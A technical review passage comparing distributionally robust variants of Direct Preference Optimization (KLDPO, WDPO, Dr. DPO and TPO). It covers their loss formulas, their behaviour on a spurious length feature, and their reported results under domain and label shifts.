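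Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, propose two methods that differ in how they measure distance. KLDPO uses KL divergence. A distribution has a finite KL divergence from the training data only if it contains no new pairs, so KLDPO can change how much each stored pair counts but can't add anything. The worst distribution gives each pair a weight proportional to

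$$e^{\ell_\theta(z)/\tau}$$

The temperature $\tau$ stands in for the radius, with a smaller $\tau$ corresponding to a larger radius. For the larger Llama models, Xu and colleagues used values as low as 0.005. At 0.005, a pair whose loss is 0.01 higher than another's gets 7.4 times the weight, so a few difficult pairs can dominate a training step.

WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the training examples to turn one distribution into another. It therefore allows pairs that are slightly different from the stored ones. Solving this problem exactly is impractical, so WDPO adds a penalty to the loss on each pair:

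$$\ell_\theta(z)+\rho_o\,\|\nabla_z\ell_\theta(z)\|^2$$

The gradient measures how quickly the loss changes as the input changes. Because text can't change by a small amount, Xu and colleagues calculate the gradient with respect to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. They use penalty strengths $\rho_o$ of 0.005 and 0.01.

Neither method covers a shift from Reddit posts to news articles. A distribution of news articles has an infinite KL divergence from a dataset of Reddit posts. Its Wasserstein distance is finite, but the theorem that justifies WDPO's penalty assumes a radius that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the number of pairs $n$ grows. That suits the sampling error in a finite dataset, but not a fixed difference between two domains.

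Both robust methods also have a weaker statistical guarantee than ordinary DPO. For log-linear policies, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the learned weights shrinks at a rate of at least $n^{-1/4}$ for both methods, where $n$ is the number of preference pairs, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. Halving the error bound therefore takes 16 times as many pairs with the robust methods and 4 times as many with ordinary DPO. They leave open whether a better analysis could improve the robust rate.

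### Dr. DPO and TPO

A pair can have a high loss because it represents a rare but important case, or because someone labelled it wrongly. KLDPO increases its weight in both situations. Dr. DPO, which Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, does the opposite. Its loss is

$$-\beta'\log\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\ell_\theta(z)/\beta'}\big]$$

This gives more weight to pairs with a low loss. In an example from the paper, one correctly labelled pair has a loss of 0.1 and one mislabelled pair has a loss of 1.0. When $\beta'$ is 0.1, their weights are about 2 and 0, so the mislabelled pair has almost no effect.

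Wu and colleagues also let the weights of the stored pairs vary within a certain KL divergence of the training data. Their formula selects the distribution on which the model already does best, although they describe the method as optimising against the worst case. They replace the KL limit with a parameter, $\beta'$, and recommend a default of 1.

TPO, proposed by Jian and Yang, sets separate radii for changes in the mixture of groups in the data, in the prompts within a group, and in the labels on the pairs. It keeps the stored responses fixed, so it does not model a change in who writes them.

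For the labels, TPO assumes that up to a share $\rho$ of the verdicts on each pair could be reversed. Reversing a verdict changes the loss from $-\log\sigma(m)$ to $-\log\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin, and the difference between these is exactly $m$. The worst case therefore adds a penalty whenever the margin is positive:

$$-\log\sigma(m)+\rho\max(m,0)$$

Unlike the ordinary DPO loss, this loss has its minimum at a finite margin, which is $\ln((1-\rho)/\rho)$ for $\rho$ below one half, or about 2.2 when $\rho$ is 0.1.

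TPO shifts the prompt embeddings slightly in the direction that most increases the loss and trains on the shifted embeddings. It also gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss, up to a limit set by the third radius.

Jian and Yang chose the radii by trying several values and keeping those with the best accuracy on validation data from the training distribution. As a result, the tuning used no information about the test, but the radii don't reflect how different the target domain is likely to be.

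### Robust losses and a misleading feature

The earlier example of 1,000 pairs shows what reweighting can and can't do about a spurious feature. The table shows the weights that minimise each loss on the unequal version, using only the label part of TPO.

| Loss | Core weight | Length weight | Length weight divided by core weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.228 | 0.381 | 0.31 |
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 0.614 | 0.191 | 0.31 |
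| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 2.457 | 0.762 | 0.31 |
| TPO label penalty, ρ = 0.1 | 0.815 | 0.283 | 0.35 |

KLDPO halves both weights and Dr. DPO doubles them. With Dr. DPO's default of $\beta'=1$, the weights would grow without limit, because the loss treats the minority of verdicts that favour the worse response as mistakes. None of these losses reduces the policy's reliance on length relative to quality, whereas tie training roughly halved it.

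KLDPO has a higher average loss than ordinary DPO in the target domain from the earlier example (0.583 against 0.540) because it guards against a different shift. At the ordinary DPO solution, the worse response wins 20% of the pairs, and KLDPO's weights raise this to 50%, so quality no longer predicts the winner in the reweighted data. The best protection against that shift is to weaken every preference. In the target domain, quality matters as much as before and only the link with length reverses.

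WDPO would also do little to separate the two features. In a log-linear policy whose inputs are the features, the gradient of the loss with respect to them is proportional to the weights, so WDPO's gradient penalty shrinks core and spurious weights alike. Reweighting groups, as TPO does, could help if the groups captured the relevant difference and the policy could not fit them all at once. Here, the policy already fits both the pairs where the better response is longer and those where it is shorter, so giving either group more weight changes nothing.

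### Tests of WDPO, KLDPO and Dr. DPO

Xu and colleagues first trained GPT-2, a small older model, to write text that expressed mostly fear, then gradually shifted the standard for judging its responses towards anger. DPO did best near the training standard and got worse as the test standard moved away from it, while WDPO and KLDPO stayed fairly steady. They also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on two of the quality scores from the reward model ArmoRM. Both robust methods beat DPO on five ArmoRM scores, including some not used in training. Both experiments changed the standard for judging responses but kept the same kind of prompt.

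KLDPO's most striking gains over DPO were on tasks unrelated to the preference data. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with KLDPO ($\tau = 0.01$) scored 75% on following precise instructions and 22% on difficult maths, compared with 62% and 3% with DPO. It did worse on multistep reasoning, scoring 36% compared with 44% with DPO.

The 8-billion-parameter DPO comparison model scored only 3% in maths, which suggests that training had damaged it, since the much smaller 1-billion-parameter model scored 8% after DPO. Jian and Yang trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on different data and measured 75.4% on instructions and 19.5% on maths, close to KLDPO's scores. They used a $\beta$ of 0.1 and one pass through the data, while Xu and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.01 and two passes. KLDPO may therefore have mainly prevented damage that a less aggressive DPO run would also have avoided.

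Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO by reversing a share of the training labels in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. With 40% reversed, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters won 61.65% of comparisons after Dr. DPO and 49.00% after DPO. With the original labels, the win rates were 56.67% and 54.36%. Dr. DPO did better with 40% of the labels reversed than with none, which suggests that these win rates are noisy. The test prompts also came from the same source as the training data, so the experiment measures robustness to label errors rather than generalisation to a new domain.

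### How far TPO's tests are from a real change of domain

Jian and Yang compared TPO with DPO under shifts in the groups, the prompts, the preferences, and all three together. The table gives the share of test pairs that each model ranked correctly, with the shifted score averaged over the four shifts.

| Model | DPO, source (%) | TPO, source (%) | DPO, shifted (%) | TPO, shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
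| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 86.87 | 86.95 | 82.63 | 85.19 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.60 | 79.69 | 76.08 | 80.03 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 88.75 | 90.57 | 87.60 | 88.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.24 | 90.55 | 83.98 | 89.22 |

TPO beat DPO on shifted data by 1 to 5 points. For the two Qwen models, it also reduced the drop from source to shifted data. For the two Llama models, source accuracy improved at least as much as shifted accuracy, so TPO improved accuracy overall without narrowing the gap. Scores for the two smaller models often varied by half a point to a point between random seeds, so the 1-point gain for the smaller Llama is uncertain.

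The other robust methods did less well on this benchmark. On the shifted data, WDPO was about 1 point better than DPO with the smallest Qwen model and about 1 point worse with the smallest Llama model. Dr. DPO was worse than DPO with both models.

DPO lost 1 to 4 points under these shifts, far less than in the move from Reddit to news. All the text came from a dataset of short social media posts labelled by emotion, and each prompt was the first four tokens of a post. Jian and Yang changed the prompts by replacing at most one word with a synonym, and only if it was one of six words such as "happy" or "afraid". They changed the groups by sorting the same posts into six clusters and altering the proportions.

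The change in preferences was nominally the largest. The training standard gave anger a weight of 0.2 and fear a weight of 0.8, and the test standard swapped them. But DPO models trained on the first standard ranked between 74% and 87% of pairs correctly under the second, so the two standards must agree on most of the test pairs. Accuracy at ranking supplied pairs also doesn't show whether the models wrote better text.

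Jian and Yang tested a larger change by training on UltraFeedback and evaluating on six difficult benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths and instruction following. Llama-3.2-1B averaged 28.30% after DPO, 28.00% after WDPO, 28.77% after TPO and 28.95% after Dr. DPO. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 41.8% after DPO and 43.0% after TPO with the best of three label radii, and more than half of that gain came from instruction following.

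These experiments did not test new kinds of writing task, such as summarising news after training on Reddit. On that task, adding existing news summaries to the SFT data raised DPO's win rate by 10 points for Llama and 25 for OLMo, without changing the loss.
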